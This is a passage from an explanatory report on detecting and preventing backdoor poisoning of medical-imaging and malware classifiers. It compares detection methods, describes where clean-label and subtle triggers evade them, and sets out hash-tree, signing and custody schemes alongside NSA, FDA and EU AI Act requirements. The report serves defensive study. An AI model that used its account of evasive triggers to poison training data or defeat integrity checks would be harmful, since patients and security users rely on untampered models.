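A hospital would do better to have a specialist look at the 75 images than to delete them automatically. The specialist might also notice a shared mark more easily by seeing the images together, although nobody appears to have tested this with radiologists.

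### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) is based on the idea that a network can give two images the same answer for different reasons. A backdoored network classifies a healthy X-ray as "normal" because the lungs are clear, but it classifies an altered pneumonia X-ray as "normal" because of the trigger, even though the features it extracts from that image may still contain signs of pneumonia.

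The developer trains a network on the suspect data, takes the features from its last hidden layer and compresses them into a shorter list. The developer then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to split each class into two groups of similar examples, and inspects the group that looks unusual.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means returns two groups whether or not anyone has altered the data. The developer therefore needs a second rule to decide whether either group is suspicious, such as flagging a group only if it is small or clearly separate from the other. The survey adds that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, may not separate the groups well.

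### A test on chest X-rays

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) ran both tests on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 4,708 training X-rays reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. The trigger was a white square three pixels wide near one corner. The attack also gave each altered image a false label, which on the X-rays trained the model to classify pneumonia as "normal".

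The clustering test flagged the smaller group only if it made up 35% or less of its class. A combined score gave equal weight to this flag and to the image's spectral rank within its class. The table shows averages over five training runs. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data and poisoning rate (whole set) | Attack success rate | Altered images found by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Combined AUROC |
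|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

Clustering raised no false alarms on unaltered X-rays in any of the five runs. On unaltered CIFAR-10, it raised none in three runs but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 pictures in the other two. The runs differed only in the random starting point of training, and Tamang has no explanation for the false alarms.

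The AUROC understates how well the spectral test did on the X-rays. Tamang ranked images within each class, so the most unusual images in the untouched pneumonia class also got top scores. This ranking would have limited the AUROC to 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three poisoning rates even if the test had put every altered X-ray above every genuine one in the "normal" class. The measured values are almost identical to these limits.

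Clustering probably flagged nothing on CIFAR-10 because the attack was so large. Altering 10% of the dataset moved 5,000 pictures into a target class that already had 5,000. Altered pictures then made up half the class, which was too large a share for the 35% rule.

Tamang doesn't explain the spectral failure, but simple geometry may. Suppose a share f of the class is altered, and the altered and unaltered groups are a distance D apart. The class average then lies f·D from the unaltered group and (1 − f)·D from the altered one. At the 1% poisoning rate, f is about 9%, and the altered pictures' squared distance from the average is about 100 times that of the unaltered ones. When f is 50%, the two distances are equal, so the score can't separate the groups.

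This failure is less worrying than it looks, because a developer who counted the labels would see that one class had doubled in size.

The study doesn't show that combining the tests is better than clustering alone. In one X-ray run, clustering flagged every altered image with no false alarms, while the combined test, which required both to agree, flagged only 61.7% of them.

Tamang didn't try clean-label poisoning or a trigger spread across the whole image, such as FIBA's. The white square covered more than 1% of each tiny picture, and a radiologist could easily have questioned the false labels. The X-ray results therefore show that these tests can detect an attack that would probably also be caught by a second reading.

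### When the labels are correct

Experiments on ordinary pictures suggest that results for clean-label poisoning vary widely. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran both tests against dirty-label attacks and Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the retrained model correctly classified pictures containing the trigger. A model without a backdoor would score about 86%. The last column is for their own method, explained below.

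| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| False labels, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Correct labels, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

The paper defines the rate as a share of the training set. For the clean-label attacks, it is probably a share of the target class, because another test used a rate of 10%, and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set would be every picture in one class.

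Surprisingly, spectral signatures stopped the clean-label attacks but failed against the attacks that used false labels. With 5% of the training data altered, about a third of the target class would be altered pictures, which would have moved the class average well towards them. That can't fully explain the failure at 1.5%. Tran and colleagues took their altered pictures from one class at a time, whereas pictures from many classes may form a looser group that is harder to find.

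Other clean-label attacks defeat the spectral test. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied it to a class of 800 pictures, 100 of them altered so that the trigger wasn't visible. The class to examine was specified in advance, and the test flagged 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes it found none of the altered pictures, although 135 pictures chosen at random would have included about 17. On malware, the test did little better than chance against Severi and colleagues' attack.

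### Is it a trigger or a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no test can work on every attack, because a program that has only the data cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. Both are patterns that some examples share and that help predict a label.

In one demonstration, researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing any labels. The model trained on these pictures became more likely to call other animals and objects "cat" when the researchers added a hat. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, and the pictures don't prove that someone added the hats to mislead a model.

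A backdoor can exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, whatever else it shows. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that activation clustering couldn't distinguish sets containing such natural triggers from sets of clean images.

The same problem could occur in a hospital. Suppose most patients with a certain implant have heart failure. A model may learn to treat the implant as a sign of heart failure. An attacker would strengthen that rule by adding the heart failure label to images of patients who had the implant but didn't have heart failure. Someone checking the images alone couldn't tell whether the rule came from the hospital's patients or from an attacker.

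Detection is possible only with an additional assumption about the attack or the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues describe four that existing defences use:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Altered examples form a separate group in the model's features | The attacker designs them to blend in |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | The trigger is a hat or covers the whole image |
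| Altered examples don't help the model classify clean ones | The labels are correct, so the examples are still useful |
| Every important natural feature appears in more examples than the attacker can alter | Some important features are rare |

The last assumption is particularly doubtful in medicine, where a disease that matters a great deal may appear in only a few dozen images.

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the labelled answer on examples with a certain feature when k training examples contain it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

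strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor must be strong at some value of k, because the trigger has no effect on the model's output when k is zero but controls it after training on all the altered examples. If another feature is stronger, an attacker could use that one instead, so a defender has reason to look for it too.

To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small models per attack, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much every training picture affected the model's output on every other picture. They searched for groups of pictures that strongly supported one another and usually removed the top 10%. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose to 83–85% in all eight tests, and clean accuracy fell by about two to three percentage points.

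The method is too expensive for most developers, and it needed adjusting in one test. When 5% of the data was altered, half of the dataset still contained so many altered pictures that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers solved this by training on 30% of the data instead, but a developer who didn't know about the attack might not realise the adjustment was necessary.

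It could also remove examples of rare diseases. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature, because one more picture of the breed quickly improves the model's accuracy on it. A rare form of pneumonia would have the same property.

This argument applies to tests that use only the data and the model, not to checks against outside evidence such as a hash or an earlier copy.

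### Learning from a few verified examples

Confirmed examples of the attack can replace some of the guesswork. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used only 22 verified CIFAR-10 pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two known to be altered. They trained a network on a different picture collection to measure how similar two pictures are. It then gave each unverified picture a score:

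score = sum of exp(τ·s)·g / sum of exp(τ·s)

Both sums run over the verified pictures. Here s is the similarity to a verified picture, g is 1 if that picture is altered and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much more the closest matches count. SAGE removes pictures that score at least 0.5.

For example, when τ is 13, a picture with a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 20 clean examples and 0.9 to each of the two altered ones scores 0.95, and SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the altered ones is 0.6 instead, it scores 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

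Han and colleagues tested SAGE on clean-label backdoors that altered 10% of one class, or 1% of the whole set. SPECTRE is a later, stronger version of the spectral test. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Unusual pictures, small patch | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
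| Unusual pictures, faint overlaid picture | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| Unusual pictures, wave pattern | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

The last three attacks come from *Wicked Oddities*. Activation clustering had almost no effect on them. SAGE did much better, and clean accuracy stayed above 94% on all three, but the attacks still worked a quarter to almost half of the time, so they remain dangerous.

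The paper gives detailed removal counts only for attacks without a trigger, which make a model misclassify one chosen picture. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 altered pictures on average, but 35% to 51% of the pictures it removed were clean.

A radiologist could quickly confirm the labels of the 20 clean X-rays in the verified set, but a correct label doesn't prove that nobody has altered the image. The two altered examples would be much harder to find. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the altered pictures whose labels were correct. If 1% of a dataset were altered and a radiologist recognised 14% of the altered images, they would have to read about 1,400 images on average to find two, or about 14,000 if 0.1% were altered.

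Specialists also suspect many genuine images of being altered, as the mammogram study showed, and a genuine X-ray marked as altered would mislead SAGE. The researchers didn't test how mistakes in the verified set affect SAGE.

A more practical source of altered examples would be an old backup or a partial set of hashes. If a few records no longer matched, the developer would have some confirmed altered examples without relying on visual inspection, and SAGE could use them to search the rest. Specialists could then choose clean examples that covered the rare presentations. This coverage probably matters, because SAGE removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures when the researchers picked the clean examples at random, but only about 200 when they balanced them across the classes.

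Han and colleagues warn that SAGE may work less well on medical images, because its measure of similarity was trained on ordinary photographs. A hospital would need to train a new measure on scans from outside the suspect dataset.

### Repairing a malware detector

A company that buys a finished malware detector may never see the training data. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) tried to repair such a detector with a small set of clean files.

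PBP first looks for the parts of the suspect model that support the backdoor. It trains a new network on clean files while pushing its internal activity to match averages stored in the suspect model. Those averages come from the original training data, including any altered files, so the parts of the new network that change most may support the backdoor. PBP then adds random noise to the suspect model and trains it on the clean files, repeatedly reversing the usual changes to the corresponding parts.

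The researchers tested it on Severi and colleagues' attack on EMBER and on Jigsaw Puzzle, the Android attack designed to protect one malware family. The set of clean files was 10% the size of the training set.

| Data and poisoning rate | Attack success before | After ordinary retraining on clean files | After PBP | Clean accuracy before and after PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 99.0%, 96.6% |
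| EMBER, 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 17.6% | 99.0%, 96.4% |
| Android, 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% | 98.5%, 96.8% |
| Android, 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 98.6%, 96.9% |
| Android, 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.9% | 98.6%, 96.9% |

The abstract's claim that PBP reduces attack success from 100% to almost 0% is true only of some Android tests. On EMBER, about one in six malicious files containing the trigger still evaded detection after PBP.

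The EMBER result is also weak evidence that PBP removes backdoors, because the trigger got malware past a model trained on clean data up to 90% of the time. Most of the trigger's effect therefore came from features that already made a file look harmless, like the tennis ball in ImageNet. PBP made the detector more likely to flag such files, which is useful but different from removing something the attacker planted. The Android result is more convincing because that trigger had almost no effect on a clean model.

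The repair makes a malware detector considerably less accurate. On EMBER, the error rate rose from 1.0% to 3.4% at the lowest poisoning rate, and the researchers attribute the increase to harmless files that the repaired model misclassifies as malware. If all the extra errors were false alarms, they would affect nearly 5% of the harmless test files. Further training on the Android data recovered part of the lost accuracy while the attack success rate stayed below 9%.

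PBP also worked on the Android data with just under 1,000 clean apps. Nguyen and colleagues suggest collecting clean files from public malware archives, but an attacker could have submitted files there too. The researchers didn't test PBP with altered files in the clean set. Reusing filtered training data may not be a good alternative. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) found that repairs using such data preserved a model's accuracy but could leave the backdoor in place.

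No independent test of PBP appears to have been published. PBP also can't repair the tree-based detectors that Severi and colleagues mainly attacked, because those detectors lack the internal averages it uses.

### What the defender must have

The choice of method depends less on its best score than on what the defender can get hold of.

| Method | What the defender needs | Tested on medical or malware data? |
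|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | All the training data and a guess at how many examples are altered | Yes, both |
| Activation clustering | All the training data | Yes, tiny chest X-rays |
| Strongest-feature search | All the training data and the computing power to train 100,000 models | No |
| SAGE | All the training data, some verified clean examples and a few known altered ones | No |
| Human label audit | The data and specialists' time | Partly, in studies of altered scans |
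| PBP | The model's internal numbers and a clean set | Yes, malware |
| Comparing several models' answers | Only the models' answers | No |

A developer who trains on a tampered dataset has the most options, and can also measure how easily its training process would learn a backdoor. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) measure this by adding a large, easily learned trigger to a growing share of the data until the model responds to it. They argue that any realistic trigger would be harder to learn, so a real attacker would have to alter more of the data. By changing ordinary training settings, they raised the required share by a factor of three to five, with a small loss of accuracy. A backdoor that had needed 50 altered X-rays would then need 150 to 250, and a random check would be more likely to find one. The measurement doesn't show whether anyone has altered the data.

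A hospital that buys a finished model usually has neither the training data nor the model's weights, but it could try to clean each image before giving it to the model. *SemPurify* (2026) did this on three datasets of ordinary pictures and reduced average attack success to between 1% and 3%, but average accuracy after cleaning was only 83% to 86%. The paper doesn't report results for medical scans, where cleaning that removes a faint trigger might also remove a faint nodule.

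Inspecting the model alone can also fail when the company that trained it is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves the model looking exactly like a clean one. This method requires control over training, which someone who can only alter stored data doesn't have, so the result doesn't rule out finding a backdoor planted by altering the data after it was labelled.

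## Integrity records, custody controls and official requirements

Statistical tests can miss a well-designed trigger. A developer with a trustworthy record of what the specialists labelled can detect tampering without knowing what the trigger looks like, because any altered file will differ from the record. But the record has to tie each file to its label, and people who can change the data must not be able to change the record.

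### What the record has to contain

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash. A common type, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same hash, so an attacker can't alter an X-ray without changing its hash.

A plain list of image hashes leaves two gaps. It doesn't protect the label table at all. It can also miss a swap: if an attacker exchanges the file names of a healthy X-ray and one with a nodule, every file in the folder still has a hash on the list, but both labels are now false. The labelling software should therefore create one record for each reading and hash the whole record:

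record hash = H(image hash, image ID, label, reader, time)

H is the hash function, and changing any of the five items changes its result. Where three radiologists read each image, each reading needs its own record so that nobody can edit two of the three votes unnoticed.

The software should hash the file it is displaying when the specialist submits the answer. If it waits until export, perhaps a week later, someone may already have altered the file.

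For medical images, a second hash of the pixel values alone helps developers tell a metadata edit from a change to the picture. Deleting a patient's name from a DICOM tag, for example, changes the file hash but not the pixel hash.

A malware record would need different contents, since usually no analyst has looked at the file. It could hold hashes of the program and of its row of numbers, the date of the scan, the number of engines that flagged it and the label. Recording the number of detections would expose a changed threshold, because some labels would no longer match their counts under the stated rule.

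### One changed pixel

A hash tree, often called a Merkle tree, combines all of these record hashes into one. A program joins the record hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single top hash remains:

parent = H(left hash, right hash)

Suppose a dataset has eight X-rays, and someone changes the brightness of one pixel in image 3 from 118 to 119. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

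| Hash of | On the day of labelling | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Image 3 | 7c1e | b052 |
| Record 3 | 41d9 | e7a3 |
| Records 3 and 4 | 9f60 | 2c8b |
| Records 1 to 4 | d3a7 | 586e |
| Records 5 to 8 | 60bf | 60bf |
| All eight records (top hash) | a815 | 1f94 |

No radiologist would see the difference in the picture, but every hash between the image and the top of the tree has changed. The hash of records 5 to 8 is the same as before. A program with a copy of the old tree can therefore follow the mismatches down to record 3, while someone who kept only the top hash would know only that something was wrong.

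The tree also lets a developer check one record without the rest of the dataset. To check record 3 of eight, the developer needs the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. Combining these in order with the hash of record 3 should reproduce the top hash. Eight records require three further hashes because 2³ = 8. A dataset of 100,000 records requires about 17, because 16 levels cover only 65,536 records (2¹⁶) and 17 levels cover 131,072 (2¹⁷). At 32 bytes each, 17 hashes occupy 544 bytes.

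A developer who holds the whole dataset gains little from this, because they have to hash every file anyway and could use a signed list instead. The tree is more useful for partial copies, which are common in medicine. If the four public sets behind the AMPLIFAI liver dataset had signed trees, for example, its builders could pass on a short string of hashes with each case. Users could then check the cases without downloading all four sets, although they still couldn't tell whether any cases were missing.

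### Who signs, and when to check

The top hash can't reliably reveal tampering if it is stored unprotected beside the data, because someone with write access to both could alter 100 images, rebuild the tree and replace the top hash.

The labelling party should therefore sign it. Only the signer's secret key can produce a valid digital signature, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signed statement should include the dataset's version, the number of records and the date, or an attacker could pass off an old signed version as the current one.

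It isn't obvious who the labelling party is. If the labelling server signs automatically, its administrators can get a signature for anything. It would be safer for each specialist to sign the top hash of their own readings at the end of a session. For a dataset like VinDr-CXR, that would mean giving keys to 17 radiologists, some of whom would probably not keep them secure. The specialists would also have to trust the software to hash the same images it showed them.

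*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other security agencies, recommends that the developer verify the database's certificate before each training run that uses the data. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

At an assumed 500 megabytes a second, a computer could hash the 440 GB version of CheXpert in about 15 minutes. In the earlier calculation, specialists needed at least 500 hours of rereading for a 95% chance of finding even one of 100 altered records among 100,000, whereas the hash check would find all 100.

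The program has to check the copy that the model will read. If it checks only the archive, and a script later copies the files to another machine, an intruder on that machine can alter them after the check.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

Hashes and signatures can't detect tampering that happened before labelling, such as a trigger added to a scan at the CT scanner or to a program before it was uploaded to VirusTotal. Likewise, a hospital that hashes a ten-year-old dataset today can detect only later changes.

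An intruder who steals a signing key can alter the data, build a new hash tree and sign it with a valid signature. One defence is to publish the top hash on the day of signing somewhere the intruder can't edit, such as a journal article or another institution's records. The top hash of the altered data then won't match the published one. Keeping the key in a device that signs without revealing it also helps, although an intruder who controls the connected computer may be able to make the device sign.

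A dishonest signer is harder to deal with, because an annotation vendor's employee can sign false labels and the record will preserve them. The signature still has some value because it shows who vouched for each label. Finding the false labels requires a second reading, but if that reading turns up obvious nodules marked "no nodule", and most come from one reader, an investigator knows where to look first.

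Legitimate changes are probably the biggest practical problem. Hardly anyone trains on the files that the radiologists saw. Once a script has shrunk the X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, none of the files matches its original hash, so the scheme reports 15,000 alterations even though nobody has attacked the training set.

Each such step therefore needs its own signed record, which should contain:

- the top hash of the data before the change and the top hash after it
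- the hash of the program that made the change, with its settings
- the person who ran it, and the date

The NSA and its partners recommend that the original data be signed, and that each revision be signed by the person who made it. If a developer resizes, crops or flips an image and keeps the result, the new version should become a new entry with the changes documented.

The person who resizes the images is one of the people best placed to tamper with them. They could add a trigger to 100 of the small images, sign the result and leave a chain of records that looks complete. Someone else can catch this by running the same program on the signed originals and comparing the top hashes. This works only if the program gives identical output every time. Different versions of an image library may round pixel values differently, so a team that wants to use this check has to settle on one software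 version before it starts.

If an attacker got Wang and colleagues' camouflaged images into the dataset before labelling, the originals, the resizing program and the small versions would all match their records, but the model would learn from pictures no radiologist had seen. The labelling tool could prevent this by also showing the radiologist the small version.

Label corrections and majority votes need the same treatment as resizing. If a radiologist changes a label, the new record should point to the old one instead of replacing it.

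### Separation of duties, write-once storage and change logs

A signature reveals a change afterwards. Custody controls make the change harder in the first place, or leave better evidence of who made it.

In a small project, one data engineer may export the labels, resize the images, keep the list of hashes and start the training, and so can alter anything without being caught. Separation of duties divides this work so that no single person can both change the data and approve the change. The specialists sign their readings, the data engineer prepares the files, someone outside the data team keeps the signed top hashes, and the training team runs a checking program that the engineer can't edit. An attacker would then need a second person or a second stolen account. A research group of three people can't divide the work like this, but it could deposit its top hash with a journal or repository,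 which costs almost nothing.

Files in write-once storage can't be changed or deleted before a set date. This gives the developer an intact copy to restore, whereas hashes can show only that an image has changed, not what it looked like before. Write-once storage doesn't protect the working copies that most steps between labelling and training create.

It can also conflict with a patient's wish to withdraw. The NSA and its partners recommend a database to which people can only add entries, but accept that owners may sometimes have to delete old material. A hash tree makes deletion easier to accommodate because the hospital can delete the patient's image and keep only the record hash, and the top hash will still match for everyone else's records. This does not settle whether privacy law lets the hospital keep that hash.

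A change log lists each edit with the account that made it. To stop someone from rewriting it, each entry can include the hash of the entry before:

entry hash = H(previous entry hash, description of the change)

If an intruder edits or deletes an old entry in a hash-chained log, every later hash stops matching. The intruder could recalculate the later entries, so someone outside the team should receive the latest hash every day. If 100 labels are changed the night after labelling finishes, the log shows which account changed them, but not whether its owner or a thief was using it. Someone also has to read the log to notice such changes.

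### Security agencies' advice

*AI Data Security* is the official document closest to the scheme above. The NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued it in May 2025. They recommend the signatures and the check before training, and also a signed, append-only ledger of changes, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data".

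The sheet has no legal force, so a hospital or university does not have to follow it. It describes its contents as best practices and recommended steps, and is intended mainly for defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

The agencies' guidance is strongest on protecting the stored copy. They say that whoever acquires data must protect it from insiders as well as intruders from the moment it arrives. For the transfer, they recommend encryption, hashes and a digital signature on the dataset when it comes in. They are less specific about annotation vendors' work. Their advice to sign original data would cover a vendor's labels if the vendor counted them as part of the original, but they don't describe a record that ties each label to the person who chose it and the file that person saw. They also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data is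 free from known compromised material, which doesn't help much against tampering the supplier hasn't noticed.

Some of the agencies' other suggestions fit backdoors poorly. They advise developers to treat abrupt changes in a model's performance as a possible attack and slow changes as ordinary drift, but a backdoor may cause neither. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, for instance by making slightly varied copies of existing examples. Turner and colleagues' experiments showed that such copies can even strengthen an attack. When discussing web data, the agencies acknowledge that subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers are difficult to defend against, which is a fair description of clean-label poisoning.

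In March 2026, agencies from eight countries published broader advice on AI supply chains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes the advice as a revision of an earlier Australian publication, made with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. NCSC-NZ published the New Zealand edition as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The advice is also general guidance, and each organisation decides which measures to adopt.

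Its main addition is advice on suppliers. The agencies recommend examining a vendor's security, data handling and suppliers before signing a contract, and writing security requirements, incident reporting and audit rights into it. A customer with audit rights could ask an annotation company to show who had changed the labels and when. The agencies also recommend keeping outside data on an isolated system until it has passed tests.

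The 2026 guidance is more cautious on technical matters than the 2025 sheet. The agencies note that a hash or signature only shows that data matches its source, and can't reveal changes made before publication. They describe methods for tracking every change since a dataset's creation as still under development. That is a reasonable description of practice, but each part of the scheme above already exists, and the main difficulty is getting every organisation along the route to use it.

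They also warn that comparing a model with a reference dataset is pointless if the reference data is poisoned too. This applies to any test set taken from the tampered dataset, as in the earlier X-ray example. A hospital should sign its test data separately and keep it away from the people who prepare the training data.

In a case study in the 2026 guidance, NCSC-NZ and its partners report that joint work on AI data security had "confirmed" that adversaries were already poisoning training data. This claim deserves scepticism. The 2025 advice they link to describes how poisoning works and what harm it might do, and calls it a viable threat, but doesn't identify an incident, so the case study adds nothing to the record of actual attacks.

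### The FDA's guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including many AI systems that read scans. Neither of its two relevant documents creates an enforceable duty to keep an integrity record. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's standard position that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

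The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends how to manage an AI device over its lifetime and what to submit when applying to sell it. The FDA issued it as a draft in January 2025 and still marked it "Not for implementation" in July 2026. Earlier in 2026, it had put the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance, which has lower priority than its A-list. Manufacturers don't have to follow the draft, but they might do so to avoid questions later.

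The FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), covers device design, labelling and the security documents that manufacturers should submit. "Labelling" here means the information supplied with a device, such as its instructions, not radiologists' labelling of images. The February 2026 edition made only minor changes, mainly to match new quality management rules, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

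Blue Goat Cyber, a device-security consultancy, says this guidance implements the cybersecurity requirements in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Manufacturers must meet the statute's requirements but can use a different method from the one the FDA recommends.

These requirements reach the annotation vendor only through the manufacturer. A university that publishes a set of labelled X-rays isn't applying to sell a device. The first to face the FDA's questions may be a company that trains on the X-rays years later, when it may be too late to hash the images the radiologists saw.

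### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Of these texts, only the EU's AI Act will make protection against data poisoning a legal duty. Article 15 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which can include medical AI if the device needs assessment by an outside body. The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set". It also covers attacks on pre-trained components.

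The article qualifies the duty with "where appropriate" and doesn't mention hashes, signatures or any other method. The providers who sell the systems are responsible for the security measures, according to the Act's introductory text as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The duty would affect an annotation vendor through its contract with the provider. A provider could reasonably argue that signed records are appropriate because they are cheap. It could also argue that access controls and statistical tests are sufficient, and the article alone doesn't settle which is right.

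Paragraph 5 leaves some doubt about whether it covers insiders. It begins by requiring systems to resist "unauthorised third parties", but a data engineer with permission to edit the label table is authorised and would not ordinarily be called a third party. The sentence on data poisoning has no such restriction, and it makes more sense to read it as including insiders, since they have the easiest access to the data.

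Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as employment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
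| AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) places AI embedded in medical devices under the later date, so no provider will have to meet Article 15 in December 2026. EU medical device law continues to apply in the meantime.

Malware detectors are a less clear case. A detector sold to ordinary businesses doesn't obviously fit any of the listed uses, which also include education and law enforcement. A detector that protects critical infrastructure might fit one, depending on whether its purpose counts as preventing risks to people or property.

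The rules also won't apply to many systems at first. If a company trains an X-ray model on tampered data and lawfully sells the first unit in June 2028, the 2026 regulation lets it keep selling that model after 2 August 2028 without meeting Article 15, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't clear whether retraining on a corrected dataset would count as a significant change. If it did, a company that cleaned its data could face more obligations than one that didn't.

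For medical devices, even the 2028 date is uncertain. The European Union has told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that parts of the Act, including Article 15, can be limited. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also move medical devices from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The July 2026 regulation made that move for machinery only. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to products in Section B, so if medical devices were moved there, any duty to guard against data poisoning would have to come from medical-device law.

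### How well the documents fit tampering after labelling

The table compares the two sets of security advice with Article 15 on the three places where someone could alter the data after labelling.

| Document | Force in December 2026 | At the annotation vendor | During transfer | In the stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security*, 2025 | Advice | Sign original data; ask suppliers for certification | Encrypt, hash and sign on arrival | Sign each revision; keep a ledger; check before each training run |
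| Supply-chain guidance, 2026 | Advice | Vet the vendor; put security and audit rights in the contract | Check hashes; quarantine and test | Ordinary data security; no check before each run |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not yet applicable | Only through the provider | General duty to prevent poisoning | General duty to prevent poisoning |

A hospital that combined the 2026 advice on contracts with the 2025 advice on signatures would cover most of the data's route. It would still need to create the signed record while the specialist is looking at the image, which is the step that matters most for specialist labels.

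The agencies don't report testing their advice on a medical or malware dataset, but some of the datasets described earlier use parts of it. EMBER2024 and several web image collections come with hashes, which shows that hashing is practical for hundreds of millions of images. Most of the medical collections that Kirchhoff and colleagues listed are poorly documented, and a developer can't verify a chain of custody without records.

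The way people use hashing still needs testing, although the mathematics does not. Suppose a software update re-saves 1,000 of 100,000 X-rays in a slightly different format in the same week that an attacker alters another 100. The hash check will show 1,100 mismatches. An engineer who assumes the update caused all of them and signs the new versions in one batch will also approve the attacker's changes. Researchers could test for this by planting harmless alterations at each step of a real hospital's pipeline, without telling staff which files had changed, and counting how many reached the training run.
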